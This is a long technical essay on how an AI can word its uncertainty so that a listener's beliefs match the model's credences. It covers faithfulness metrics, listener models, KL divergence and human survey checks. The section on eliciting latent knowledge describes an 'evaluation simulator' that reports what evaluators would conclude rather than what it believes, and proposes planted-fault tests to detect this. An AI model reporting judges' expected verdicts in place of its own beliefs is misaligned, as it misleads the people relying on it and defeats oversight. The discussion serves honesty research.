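To compute cMFG, researchers sort answers into bins by sampled confidence, usually ten of equal width, and average the faithfulness within each bin. They then average the bin averages, weighting each equally. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) leaves out questions that the model declines to answer.

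Without the bins, a model could score well by always sounding certain. Suppose 90% of its answers have a sampled confidence of 0.95, the rest have 0.15, and the wording always has a decisiveness of 1. The average faithfulness over all answers is 0.87, but averaging the means of the two bins gives 0.55. A model that always sounds certain and has answers in all ten bins scores about 0.5, the same as one whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

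Yona and colleagues put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.70 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 0.66 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5, averaged over ten sets of questions. All three had special prompts to help them express their confidence faithfully. These figures, like those in the table, use a revised measure called cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence a model shows and puts equal numbers of answers in each bin. They are therefore not directly comparable with ordinary cMFG scores. A score of 0.70 still means an average gap of 0.30 between how sure the wording sounds and how consistent the answers are. Fine-tuning for faithful hedging can narrow the gap, but for now designers can't reliably read a model's credences from its ordinary prose.

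### Beliefs that trainers cannot check

The designers could at least check the measurements discussed so far against known answers, but people will often want to know things from an AI that nobody can check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its trainers cannot observe.

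Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly, so an AI that reports its beliefs and one that predicts the engineer's labels earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when someone submits code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest AI then reports the fault, while the one that predicts labels, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, says the code is correct.

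Their impossibility theorem makes this precise. They represent the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and they count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. The main assumptions are:

- The AI and its developers share the same set of variables, and each question clearly picks out one of them.
- The AI is not mistaken about what it observes directly.
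- Rewards depend only on things the developers can observe, which include the AI's answers but not its beliefs.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one situation outside it.
- Training is indifferent between AIs that perform optimally in every training situation, so any of them might come out.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. The proof compares a goal that gives a point for the most probable true answer with one that gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same behaviour is best for both goals. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and the answer that earns the point under one goal earns nothing under the other. An AI that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training and dishonest afterwards,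 and by the last assumption nothing prevents training from producing it.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, then, under some further technical conditions, every AI that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, because an honest AI would receive less reward.

The assumption of indifference is the easiest to dispute. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and if they favoured honest ones, the theorem would not apply. But they might not favour honesty, since predicting a familiar kind of judge might be easier to learn. The theorem proves that perfect feedback on answers cannot rule out training going wrong, but it doesn't give the probability that it will.

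The theorem also concerns single best guesses, such as "the code is correct", whereas belief matching needs credences. Friedl and colleagues note that proper scoring rules can reward accurate credences, but only if someone can eventually supply the truth. If a judge supplies it, the theorem's argument seems to apply to credences too. As long as the judge is always right in training, a credence that the code is correct and a credence that the judge will call it correct are the same number and get the same score.

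### When the concepts do not match

The theorem assumes that the AI and its developers share variables, which may make the problem easier than it is in practice. The owner thinks of a part as sound or unsound, but the model might represent thousands of patterns of wear, including some that the owner has never had to classify. Suppose it gives 0.85 to patterns that anyone would call sound, 0.10 to cracks, and 0.05 to patterns that hold in summer and fail in a hard frost. Its credence in "sound" is then 0.90 if the owner would call that last group sound, and 0.85 if not. Of the two sentences about the part, reverse KL selects "probably" at 0.85 and "almost certainly" at 0.90.

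An honest AI would need to translate its own concepts into the owner's. As a shortcut, it could predict what the owner would see, for instance in the inspection photographs, and report what the owner would conclude. This usually gives the same answers, but it fails when the evidence is misleading. If dirt hides a crack in the photograph, the shortcut gives "sound" when a direct translation of what the model has worked out would give "unsound". Training might still favour the shortcut, because it needs only a prediction of the evidence and a model of how people interpret it, not a translation between the two sets of concepts.

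Belief matching can't avoid this translation, because its list of outcomes is in the listener's language. Designers can make the translation easier by replacing "sound" with something more definite, such as "will run for a year without breaking", but only for distinctions they already know about.

### What this means for the target

Belief matching seems to avoid the problem with judges, since nobody has to say whether the part is sound, but this helps only if the target really is the model's credences.

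Suppose the model's internal processing amounts to a credence of 0.3 that the part is sound, because it has detected a flaw that human inspectors usually miss. Years of approval from such inspectors have trained it to state what they would conclude, so it answers 95% when the designers ask. The sentence "it is almost certainly sound" leaves the owner at 0.97. Its forward score is an excellent 0.006 nats if the target is 0.95, but a much worse 1.85 if the target is 0.3. A system that uses 0.95 therefore brings the owner's beliefs close to the inspectors' opinion instead of the model's own credence, and the error can't be detected from its score.

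A stated percentage is the most exposed to raters' influence, because it is the kind of output that people rate. Token probabilities and repeated samples are also exposed if they come from a model trained on human approval, since that training changes the probabilities of its answers. Reading them from the version before approval training removes the raters' influence, but that version learned to predict what people write, and what people write about a part may differ from what the model's own calculations imply.

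Probes are more promising because they don't depend on what the model says, and the theorem covers only training based on behaviour. But people choose the labels for the probe. If all the labels are right, a probe that detects "this is true" fits them no better than one that detects "a person would call this true". The theorem describes the same ambiguity in the model.

Designers can at least test for this problem. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying methods on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge, so that the right reading is known in advance. Designers can also plant faults that the judges miss. If the model can detect these faults but the reading still follows the judges, the reading is not a safe target. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only the kinds of fault the designers thought to plant.

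## Modelling the listener and checking the model against people

In the machine owner example, the listener model was a table that put the owner's belief at 0.8 after "it is probably sound" and at 0.97 after "it is almost certainly sound". The table gives the same numbers whether the owner trusts the machine or has just watched it break down. A better listener model needs a rule for how an answer changes the person's existing belief.

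### The literal listener

The simplest rule describes someone who takes the sentence as true and asks nothing further. Scontras and colleagues define this literal listener as

$$L_0(s\,|\,u) \propto P(s)\,t(u,s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the listener's prior credence in state $s$, and $t(u,s)$ is 1 if sentence $u$ is true in that state and 0 if not. The symbol $\propto$ means we then divide by the total so that the credences add up to 1. The listener therefore rules out every state that contradicts the sentence and rescales their credences in the rest.

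"It is probably sound" doesn't contradict either state, so $t$ must take values between 0 and 1, which the formula allows. With two outcomes, it is easier to work in odds, which are the credence in "sound" divided by the credence in "unsound". The listener multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the sentence fits a sound part than an unsound one. An owner whose credence in "sound" rises from 0.5 to 0.8 goes from odds of 1 to 4, so "probably" has a likelihood ratio of 4. By the same calculation, "almost certainly" has a ratio of about 32.

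An owner who has had trouble with the machine might start at 0.2, or odds of 0.25. "Probably" brings this owner only to 0.5, and "almost certainly" to 0.89. If the model's credence is 0.9, the forward KL is 0.368 for "probably" and less than 0.001 for "almost certainly". The two-entry table would give both owners the hedged answer, which is right for the undecided owner, but the sceptical owner should hear the confident one.

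### One round of pragmatic reasoning

A pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. Suppose the machine has four bearings, and the owner thinks it equally likely that none, some but not all, or all of them are sound. The system can say "none are sound", "some are sound" or "all are sound". Taken literally, "some are sound" is true even if all of them are.

The literal listener who hears "some" splits their credence evenly between the two states that fit. The pragmatic listener imagines a speaker who knows the state and chooses sentences by their effect on that literal listener:

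$$S_1(u\,|\,s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s\,|\,u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$C(u)$ is the cost of saying the sentence, which is zero in this example. The number $\alpha$ controls how reliably the speaker picks the most informative sentence. The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the sentence to the state, using Bayes' rule:

$$L_1(s\,|\,u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u\,|\,s)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the speaker's probabilities are proportional to the literal listener's credences, so the whole round fits in a small table. The table omits pairs in which the sentence is false, since their probabilities are all zero.

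| Sentence | State | Literal listener's credence in the state | Chance that the speaker says this in that state | Pragmatic listener's credence in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None are sound" | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Some are sound" | Some but not all | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "Some are sound" | All | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "All are sound" | All | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

If all the bearings were sound, the speaker would say "all" two times out of three. A listener who hears "some" therefore lowers their credence that all of them are sound to 0.25. With $\alpha = 4$, it would drop to 0.06.

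This inference can go wrong when the speaker is an AI that doesn't know the answer. Suppose the system has tested two bearings, found both sound, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to all four being sound. With a literal listener model, "some are sound" scores a perfect zero. But a pragmatic owner assumes that the system checked every bearing and so assigns only 0.25 to "all", which makes the actual forward KL 0.144. Scontras and colleagues describe versions of the model in which the speaker may be uncertain. A system could also tell the owner what it has checked, if its candidates include "I tested two and both are sound".

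The owner could go further and imagine a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener. In the bearings example, a second round raises the credence in "some but not all" from 0.75 to 0.83, and a third raises it to 0.875. Researchers had conjectured that every extra round makes communication better on average. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, showed that this is false. What each round can only improve, or leave unchanged, is a trade-off:

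$$G = H(U\,|\,S) + \alpha\,E[V]$$

The first term measures how randomly the speaker chooses among sentences in a given state. The second contains the expected utility, which is minus the listener's average surprisal at the true state if no sentence carries a penalty. Updating the listener's rule can't lower the utility, but updating the speaker's rule may trade some utility for more randomness, which can leave the listener further from the truth.

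The direction of the process depends on $\alpha$. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which all states are equally likely, no sentence carries a penalty, there are as many sentences as states, and every sentence applies at least slightly to every state. In this case, if $\alpha$ is below 1, the best trade-off is a speaker who picks sentences at random and conveys nothing. The best trade-off becomes a perfect code, with a different sentence for each state, when $\alpha$ is above 1.

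They also compared the recursion with data from a game in which people guessed which object a speaker meant. The standard version fitted best after one round, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and a correlation of 0.98. A variant based on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing messages at some loss of accuracy, needed five rounds to reach 0.97. The fit of both versions generally improved for a few rounds and then got worse. One round is therefore a sensible start, and designers have little reason to add more without checking the results against data from people.

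### Listeners who give evidence the wrong weight

The literal and pragmatic listeners both update by Bayes' rule, and people often don't. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use several rules from economics and psychology that describe the departures. The best known is Grether's, which raises the prior and the evidence to separate powers. For two outcomes it is

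$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{a} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{b}$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A listener gives too little weight to their prior beliefs if $a$ is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. The value of $b$ has the same effect on the weight they give the evidence.

Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the part being sound, and the owner starts at 0.5 but gives statements half their evidential weight, so $b = 0.5$ and the owner uses the square root of the likelihood ratio. To reach 90%, the owner needs odds of 9. The statement must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 81, which means telling the owner 98.8%. If the listener model is wrong and the owner takes the statement at face value, the owner ends at 98.8%. The forward KL is then

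$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.988} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.012} = 0.127$$

The opposite mistake is to say "90%" to an owner who halves the evidence. That owner ends at 75%, for a score of 0.072. (Whether telling a doubtful listener 98.8% is a lie is a separate question from whether it works.)

The form of the rule matters too. Under another rule in Cheng and colleagues' paper, the listener moves only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. An owner who starts at 0.5 and moves halfway can never get past 0.75, however strong the statement. This owner and the earlier one both give evidence "half weight" in some sense, but this one can't reach a posterior of 0.9, so exaggerating to get there would be pointless.

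### How people read probability words

All these rules need a likelihood ratio for each sentence, and for words such as "probably" it has to come from people. Surveys that ask people what probability such words convey show fairly orderly averages. The pooled table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* puts "somewhat likely" at 0.59, "quite likely" at 0.72 and "very likely" at 0.85. However, a 1982 study included in the table had an interquartile range of 0.55 to 0.85 for "likely", so about a quarter of readers were below 0.55 and another quarter above 0.85. The table uses only the midpoint of that range, 0.70.

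People disagree widely about what probability "possible" conveys. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports readings from 17% to 89%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) use a benchmark combining 20 studies of people, in which the average is about 37%. They note that readers split into one group near 0% and another near 50%, so the average describes neither group well.

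*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was more common or its consequences were more severe. "A crack is possible" might therefore raise an owner's credence in a crack more when it is said about a brake than about a door hinge.

Calling a claim likely can also affect a reader differently from calling its opposite unlikely. In the human benchmark that Petridis and colleagues use, the average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%. If a reader subtracts the second number from 100 to get the chance that the part is sound, "it is unlikely to be unsound" leaves that reader 15 percentage points more confident than "it is likely to be sound".

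How sure a speaker sounds is also different from what the reader then believes. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) asked 94 people to put a number on how sure a speaker was when using 14 expressions of uncertainty. Readers could not judge the statements for themselves; one, for example, was that someone's boss has two pets. This isolates the meaning of an expression well, but belief matching must also account for the reader's own opinion and trust in the speaker.

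Steyvers and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* according to UC Irvine (2025), came closer to measuring the reader's belief, because they asked 301 people about the answer itself rather than how sure the speaker sounded. Besides overconfidence, they measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, using three models that are now old. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the model's normal explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

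The improvement from matching the wording to the model's confidence came from a simulation. Participants saw explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and the researchers kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases participants were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they had little relevant knowledge of their own. This is good evidence that a system can move people's beliefs towards its own by choosing its words, though choosing among three levels of hedging is much simpler than predicting a particular person's posterior.

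### Scoring over a range of listeners

If readers differ, the designers can list several kinds of listener, give each a weight $w_k$ for how common it is, and average the scores:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_k w_k\,D(m\,\|\,l_{a,k})$$

Take the half-weight owner and the face-value owner, and suppose the system can't tell which it is talking to and thinks both equally likely.

| What the system tells the owner | Face-value owner ends at | Half-weight owner ends at | Forward KL, face value | Forward KL, half weight | Average |
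|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 94.6% | 0.946 | 0.807 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 98.8% | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.063 |

The best number to state is 94.6%, although it isn't exactly right for either owner. If the only options were 90% and 98.8%, 90% would be better. Under reverse KL, 98.8% beats 90%, by 0.033 to 0.046, so a speaker who is uncertain about the listener must still choose a direction of KL.

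Each listener's credence should be scored separately and the scores then averaged. Averaging the credences first is less work but gives a worse answer. Suppose half of all owners read a phrase as 0.99 and half as 0.81. Their average credence is 0.9, which matches the model's, so the phrase scores a perfect zero. Scored separately, the two groups get 0.144 and 0.031, which average to 0.088. "It is probably sound", if everyone reads it as 0.8, scores 0.037 and is the better answer. Scoring the average credence rewards ambiguous phrases whose misreadings cancel out, even though the person who asked gets only one of the readings.

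The average of the scores is never lower than the score of the average, because minus the logarithm is a convex function (its curve bends upwards). The gap grows as readers disagree more. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent this disagreement by describing the readings of a sentence with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 set by a mean and a concentration. High concentration means that readers largely agree.

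The average forward KL has an exact formula when readers' interpretations follow a Beta distribution. If the mean for "probably" stays at 0.8 and the concentration is 20, the score rises from 0.037 to 0.053. This removes the hedged answer's advantage, because "almost certainly" would also score 0.053 if everyone read it as 0.97. At a concentration of 5, the score for "probably" is 0.108. Yeh and colleagues compare readers' confidence with whether the answer was correct, not with the model's credences. They also built their dictionary of hedging phrases from the ratings of several language models, so its spread reflects disagreement among models, which may not match disagreement among people.

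### A language model as the listener

Designers can also predict a person's beliefs without formulas, by giving a language model a description of the person, their starting belief and a candidate answer, and asking what the person would believe next. LACIE, a training method, relies on a simulated listener. A prompted model can respond to any sentence, including ones that nobody has surveyed, but nobody wrote down its update rule, so designers can learn the rule only by testing the model.

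Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the same comments and a profile of the person. The average error in the final view was between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

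When the models had the participant's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall lean in one direction. When they had to guess it from the person's profile, all six failed. Demographic and personality details did not consistently help. As in the example of the sceptical owner, the starting view can matter more than anything else about the listener, so a system may do better to ask for it than to guess it from a profile.

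Even with the right starting point, the models' opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The last problem is the most worrying for belief matching because it has to rank candidate answers. But these were opinions on contested topics, and people may respond more predictably to an inspection report.

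Predictions for groups look better. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared models' belief changes with people's across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. The correlation was 0.86 for GPT 5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. But correlation doesn't measure whether the shifts are the right size. Gemma's followed the right pattern but were too small, so a system that relied on its predictions would exaggerate to compensate, as in the half-weight example.

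A prompted model's own opinion may also affect the opinion it predicts for the listener. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same probability phrase a higher number when they believed the statement it was attached to. The effect was much stronger in models than in people. If the model that answers the owner also plays the owner, it may overestimate how convincing "probably" will be because it already considers the part sound.

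On isolated words, language models are closer to people. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 of them on 11 expressions. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities, averaging about 51% for "possible". They also treated opposites more symmetrically than people do. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, so a simulated listener would miss most of the 15-point effect of turning the sentence round.

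Another test is whether a model interprets sentences the way it uses them. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number that word stood for. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested a harder case: sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but are very odd to assert. They asked 12 models how likely a speaker was to say such a sentence in each of 12 situations, and separately which situations a speaker who said it could be in. If a model's listener judgements followed from its speaker judgements, as in the pragmatic recursion, it would accept only situations in which it thought the speaker might say the sentence. Depending on the model family, the models accepted 2% to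 34% of the situations that their speaker judgements had ruled out. When the models reasoned before answering, this rose to between 27% and 58%.

Asking a model how it would speak and then applying Bayes' rule may therefore produce a different simulated listener than asking the model to interpret the sentence directly. The test used an unusual kind of sentence and mostly small models, so the mismatch may be smaller for everyday hedges.

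Designers can combine a language model with an explicit rule. Cheng and colleagues put Grether's formula and others into the prompt, and found that large models could roughly follow them but small ones could not. Training three small models on the formulas reduced their errors. They also fitted Grether's two parameters to verdicts from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. When given those numbers, the stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better than when given a description of the judge's persona.

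*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) instead uses a language model to break each message into separate claims, and a network of linked probabilities to update the listener's related beliefs. This method would suit the earlier cancer treatment example, where the listener wrongly inferred longer survival from lower incidence.

### A check to run on people

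Anyone with a survey tool can compare a listener model with real listeners:

1. Fix the outcomes, the model's credences and the candidate answers, and write down the listener model's prediction for each answer.
2. Ask each participant how likely each outcome is.
3. Show each participant one answer, chosen at random.
4. Ask again how likely each outcome is. The question should be about the part and not about how sure the answer sounded.
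5. Calculate each participant's divergence from the model's credences, average it for each answer, and compare the results with the predicted scores.

Suppose four people see each answer about the machine part, after starting near 0.5. (A real test would need many more.)

| Answer | Predicted credence | Credences people report | Predicted forward KL | Average forward KL for these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
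| "It is probably sound" | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.037 | 0.095 |
| "It is almost certainly sound" | 0.97 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

The predictions are off by an average of only 5 points for the first answer and 7 for the second, but they lead to the wrong choice between the two. Using this listener model would lose about 0.075 nats per answer. This loss is more informative than the size of the prediction errors, because even a large error doesn't affect the choice if the ranking stays the same.

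If reported credences have a standard deviation of 0.15, 100 people per answer give an average with a standard error of 0.015, which is enough to tell 0.75 from 0.80. Some people will answer 100%, which makes their forward KL infinite, so the analyst needs to cap the answers. When the model's credence is 0.9, someone who answered 100% contributes a KL of 0.144 if the cap is 0.99 and 0.367 if it is 0.999. It is best to choose the cap in advance and check whether a different cap changes which answer wins.

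The same data can improve the listener model. In logarithms, Grether's rule is a sum:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = a\,\ln(\text{prior odds}) + b\,\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

If the answers state percentages, the analyst can take the likelihood ratio from each percentage and estimate $a$ and $b$ by ordinary regression. The analyst should hold out half of the participants to test the fitted model. It is also useful to compare that model with one that predicts no change in the listener's beliefs, because many participants in Pohl and colleagues' study kept their original view.

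Asking people for a credence beforehand may make them stick to it afterwards. To test this, the analyst can show some participants the answer without asking for a credence first. Warstadt and Agha avoided the problem by asking different people before and after, but that design can't measure how far each person's credence moved.

The check also needs repeating once the system is in use, because listeners can learn from experience. If the system tells doubtful owners 98.8% whenever its credence is 90%, they will find more faults than it led them to expect and may trust it less. If an owner's weight on its statements drops from a half to a quarter, the system would have to say 99.98% to bring that owner to 90%.

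## Forward KL: penalising what the listener wrongly rules out

In the first example, forward KL favoured "it is probably sound" and reverse KL favoured "it is almost certainly sound". The credences were the same, so the results differ only because the two formulas measure different things. Forward KL measures how much more the truth will surprise the listener than the model, averaged over the model's own credences. Most mathematical models of conversation use forward KL, and according to one proof, it is the only acceptable way to rank answers under certain assumptions.

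### The listener's extra surprise

Suppose a mechanic later opens the machine, and the owner and the model learn whether the part is sound. The model gave "sound" a probability of 0.9. The owner gave it 0.8 after hearing "probably", or 0.97 after hearing "almost certainly". The table shows the model's and the owner's surprisal in nats, with the owner's excess over the model's in brackets.

| What the mechanic finds | Model | Owner after "probably" | Owner after "almost certainly" |
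|---|---|---|---|
| The part is sound | 0.105 | 0.223 (+0.118) | 0.030 (−0.075) |
| The part is unsound | 2.303 | 1.609 (−0.693) | 3.507 (+1.204) |

The model assigns probability 0.9 to the first row and 0.1 to the second. Averaging the numbers in brackets with those weights gives the earlier forward KL scores, 0.037 for "probably" and 0.053 for "almost certainly". An owner told "almost certainly" will usually be slightly less surprised by the outcome than someone with the model's beliefs, but would be much more surprised by a crack.

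The listener's surprisal at outcome $x$ exceeds the model's by $-\log l_a(x) + \log m(x) = \log \frac{m(x)}{l_a(x)}$. Multiplying this difference by $m(x)$ and summing over all outcomes gives $D(m\,\|\,l_a)$.

The choice of weights needs a justification. In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) derive the formula in the same way and consider a speaker at 0.9 and a listener at 0.5. The owner is also at 0.5 if the system says nothing. The listener's excess surprisal is 0.368 when weighted by the speaker's credences and −0.511 when weighted by the listener's. The second figure is negative because the listener considers the speaker overconfident and so expects the speaker to be more surprised on average. Égré and colleagues use the speaker's credences because the speaker has made an observation that the listener has not, and so can better judge how often each outcome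 will occur. This is reasonable for an AI that has read the inspection data, but less so if the owner has evidence the AI lacks, such as having just heard the part crack.

### The same ranking as a forecasting score

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so forward KL splits into two sums:

$$D(m\,\|\,l_a) = \sum_x m(x)\log m(x) \;-\; \sum_x m(x)\log l_a(x)$$

The first sum contains only the model's credences, so it is the same for every candidate answer. The second is the listener's expected logarithmic score, where a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The score is zero or negative, and higher is better. Minimising forward KL therefore means choosing the answer that would make the listener's forecasts score best on average if outcomes occurred as often as the model expects.

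For the machine part, the owner's expected score is −0.362 after "probably", −0.378 after "almost certainly" and −0.693 after silence. Under the model's beliefs, no answer can give the owner a higher expected score than the model's own, which is −0.325. Subtracting each of the owner's scores from −0.325 gives the forward KL again.

This makes the ranking easier to compute. Designers can sample 50 answers from the model about the noisy machine, look up the listener's predicted credence in each, and average the logarithms. They need the model's own credences only to measure how far the listener remains from the model, because an expected score of −0.362 could be the best possible or a poor one, depending on how uncertain the model is.

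### Ruling out something the model thinks possible

The listener's surprisal at an outcome grows without limit as their credence in it approaches zero. The forward KL is therefore infinite if an answer leads the listener to completely rule out an outcome to which the model gives any credence.

Linguists connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims. His maxim of Quality is that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, and his maxim of Quantity is roughly that they should be informative enough. A literal listener rules out every state that contradicts the sentence, so forward KL is infinite for any sentence the speaker is not certain of. A speaker who minimises forward KL with such a listener therefore always obeys Quality. Scontras and colleagues point out the same consequence for the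 standard models of conversation. Among the remaining sentences, the most informative one has the lowest score, so the speaker also obeys Quantity.

However, the penalty depends on what the listener rules out, so it enforces truthfulness only with listeners who take sentences to be true. A distrustful listener rules out nothing, so even a false sentence gets a finite score.

The requirement is also much stricter than ordinary honesty. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.999 to all four bearings being sound and 0.001 to only some of them being sound. "All are sound" scores infinity. "Some are sound", which leaves a literal listener evenly split between the two possibilities, scores 0.685 and is therefore preferred, though most people would consider "all are sound" the more honest answer. The problem is worse with language models because they almost never give an outcome a probability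 of exactly zero, and the usual correction for small samples, adding one to every count, guarantees that no probability is zero. The requirement would then forbid every flat statement that excludes an outcome on the list.

The simplest remedy is to assume that the listener never quite takes the answer at its word. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small lapse probability, which is the listener's credence that they misheard or that the answer is worthless. The listener's posterior is then a mixture:

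$$l'_a(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,l_a(x) + \varepsilon\,P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the prior. If the prior gives a third each to none, some but not all, and all of the bearings being sound, a lapse probability of 1% reduces the score of "all are sound" from infinity to 0.004. "Some are sound" still scores about 0.69, so the system now gives the sensible answer.

Every listener must keep some doubt for the average score to be finite. If 99 listeners in 100 believed the answer completely and one ignored it, the average would still be infinite, because the 99 would have ruled something out.

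### The Rational Speech Act speaker

The Rational Speech Act models from the section on listeners include a speaker who knows the true state. When the speaker is uncertain, the general rule uses the forward KL between the speaker's credences and the listener's:

$$S(a\,|\,m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[-D(m\,\|\,l_a) - C(a)]\big)$$

Here $S(a\,|\,m)$ is the probability that a speaker with credences $m$ gives answer $a$, and $\alpha$ and $C(a)$ are the reliability and cost from before. When the speaker is certain of one state, this reduces to the earlier formula.

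For the machine part, with no costs and $\alpha = 1$, the speaker says "probably" 37% of the time, says "almost certainly" 36% of the time and stays silent 27% of the time. At $\alpha = 10$ these figures are 53%, 45% and 2%, and at $\alpha = 100$ they are 84%, 16% and practically zero. The speaker's choices are random in order to describe people, who do not always find the best words. As $\alpha$ grows, the speaker approaches a system that always gives the answer with the lowest score.

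### Why "around" can beat a precise answer

Égré and colleagues use forward KL to show that a vague word can do better than any of the long, precise and uninformative statements, such as "between 2 and 97 guests came", that a careful speaker might make to avoid the infinite penalty.

They take "the number is around $n$" to mean that it lies within some distance $y$ of $n$, without specifying $y$. A listener who doesn't know $y$ considers each possible distance. Numbers close to $n$ fall within nearly all of these intervals, while distant numbers fall only within the widest, so the listener's credence in a number $k$ becomes

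$$P(k\,|\,\text{around } n) \propto P(k)\sum_{i\,\ge\,|n-k|} P(y=i)$$

Suppose the listener initially thinks every number of guests from 0 to 8 is equally likely. For "around 4", let $y$ be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The number 4 fits all five distances, 3 and 5 fit four of them, and so on down to 0 and 8, which fit only the widest. The listener's credences are therefore 5/25, 4/25, 3/25, 2/25 and 1/25, from 4 outwards. "Between 1 and 7" leaves the listener with a credence of 1/7 for each number in that range.

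The speaker has seen enough to exclude 0 and 8 and strongly suspects that the number is 4.

| Number of guests | Speaker's credence | Listener after "between 1 and 7" | Listener after "around 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 5, each | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 6, each | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 7, each | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 8, each | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The forward KL is 0.89 for "between 1 and 7" and 0.65 for "around 4". Any interval narrower than "between 1 and 7" excludes a number that the speaker thinks possible, so its forward KL is infinite. "Around 4" leaves the listener with some credence in 0 and 8, which the speaker knows to be wrong. Forward KL doesn't penalise this directly, because those terms have a weight of zero. It raises the score only by leaving the listener less credence for the other numbers.

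"Around" can do this because it conveys something about the shape of the speaker's belief. Whatever the listener believed beforehand, "around" raises their credence in numbers close to the one named relative to numbers farther away, whereas "between" leaves the ratios within its interval unchanged. In a larger simulation with $\alpha = 10$, a speaker whose belief peaked in the middle of the range from 1 to 7 said "around 4" 66% of the time and "between 1 and 7" 27% of the time. A speaker who found those seven numbers equally likely said "around 4" only 15% of the time. When the speaker and listener reasoned about each other for several more rounds, the first speaker's use of "around 4" rose from 66% to 94%.

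Lexical Uncertainty, an established relative of the model, lacks this sensitivity to shape. Its simplest listener assumes one fixed width for "around", and its speaker tries to convey both the number and what the speaker observed. Égré and colleagues prove that this speaker's choice depends only on which numbers the speaker thinks possible. Changing how likely those numbers are shifts the utility of every usable sentence by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. A belief-matching system with both features would give the same answer at a credence of 0.6 as at 0.99. Égré and colleagues avoid this by making even the simplest listener unsure of the width, and by having the speaker care only about the listener's beliefs about the number.

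The economist Barton Lipman argued that vagueness can never beat precision. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, explain that the two results do not conflict, because Lipman defines vagueness as a speaker choosing randomly between words for the same observation. A speaker who always says "around 4" in a given state of belief is not vague in that sense.

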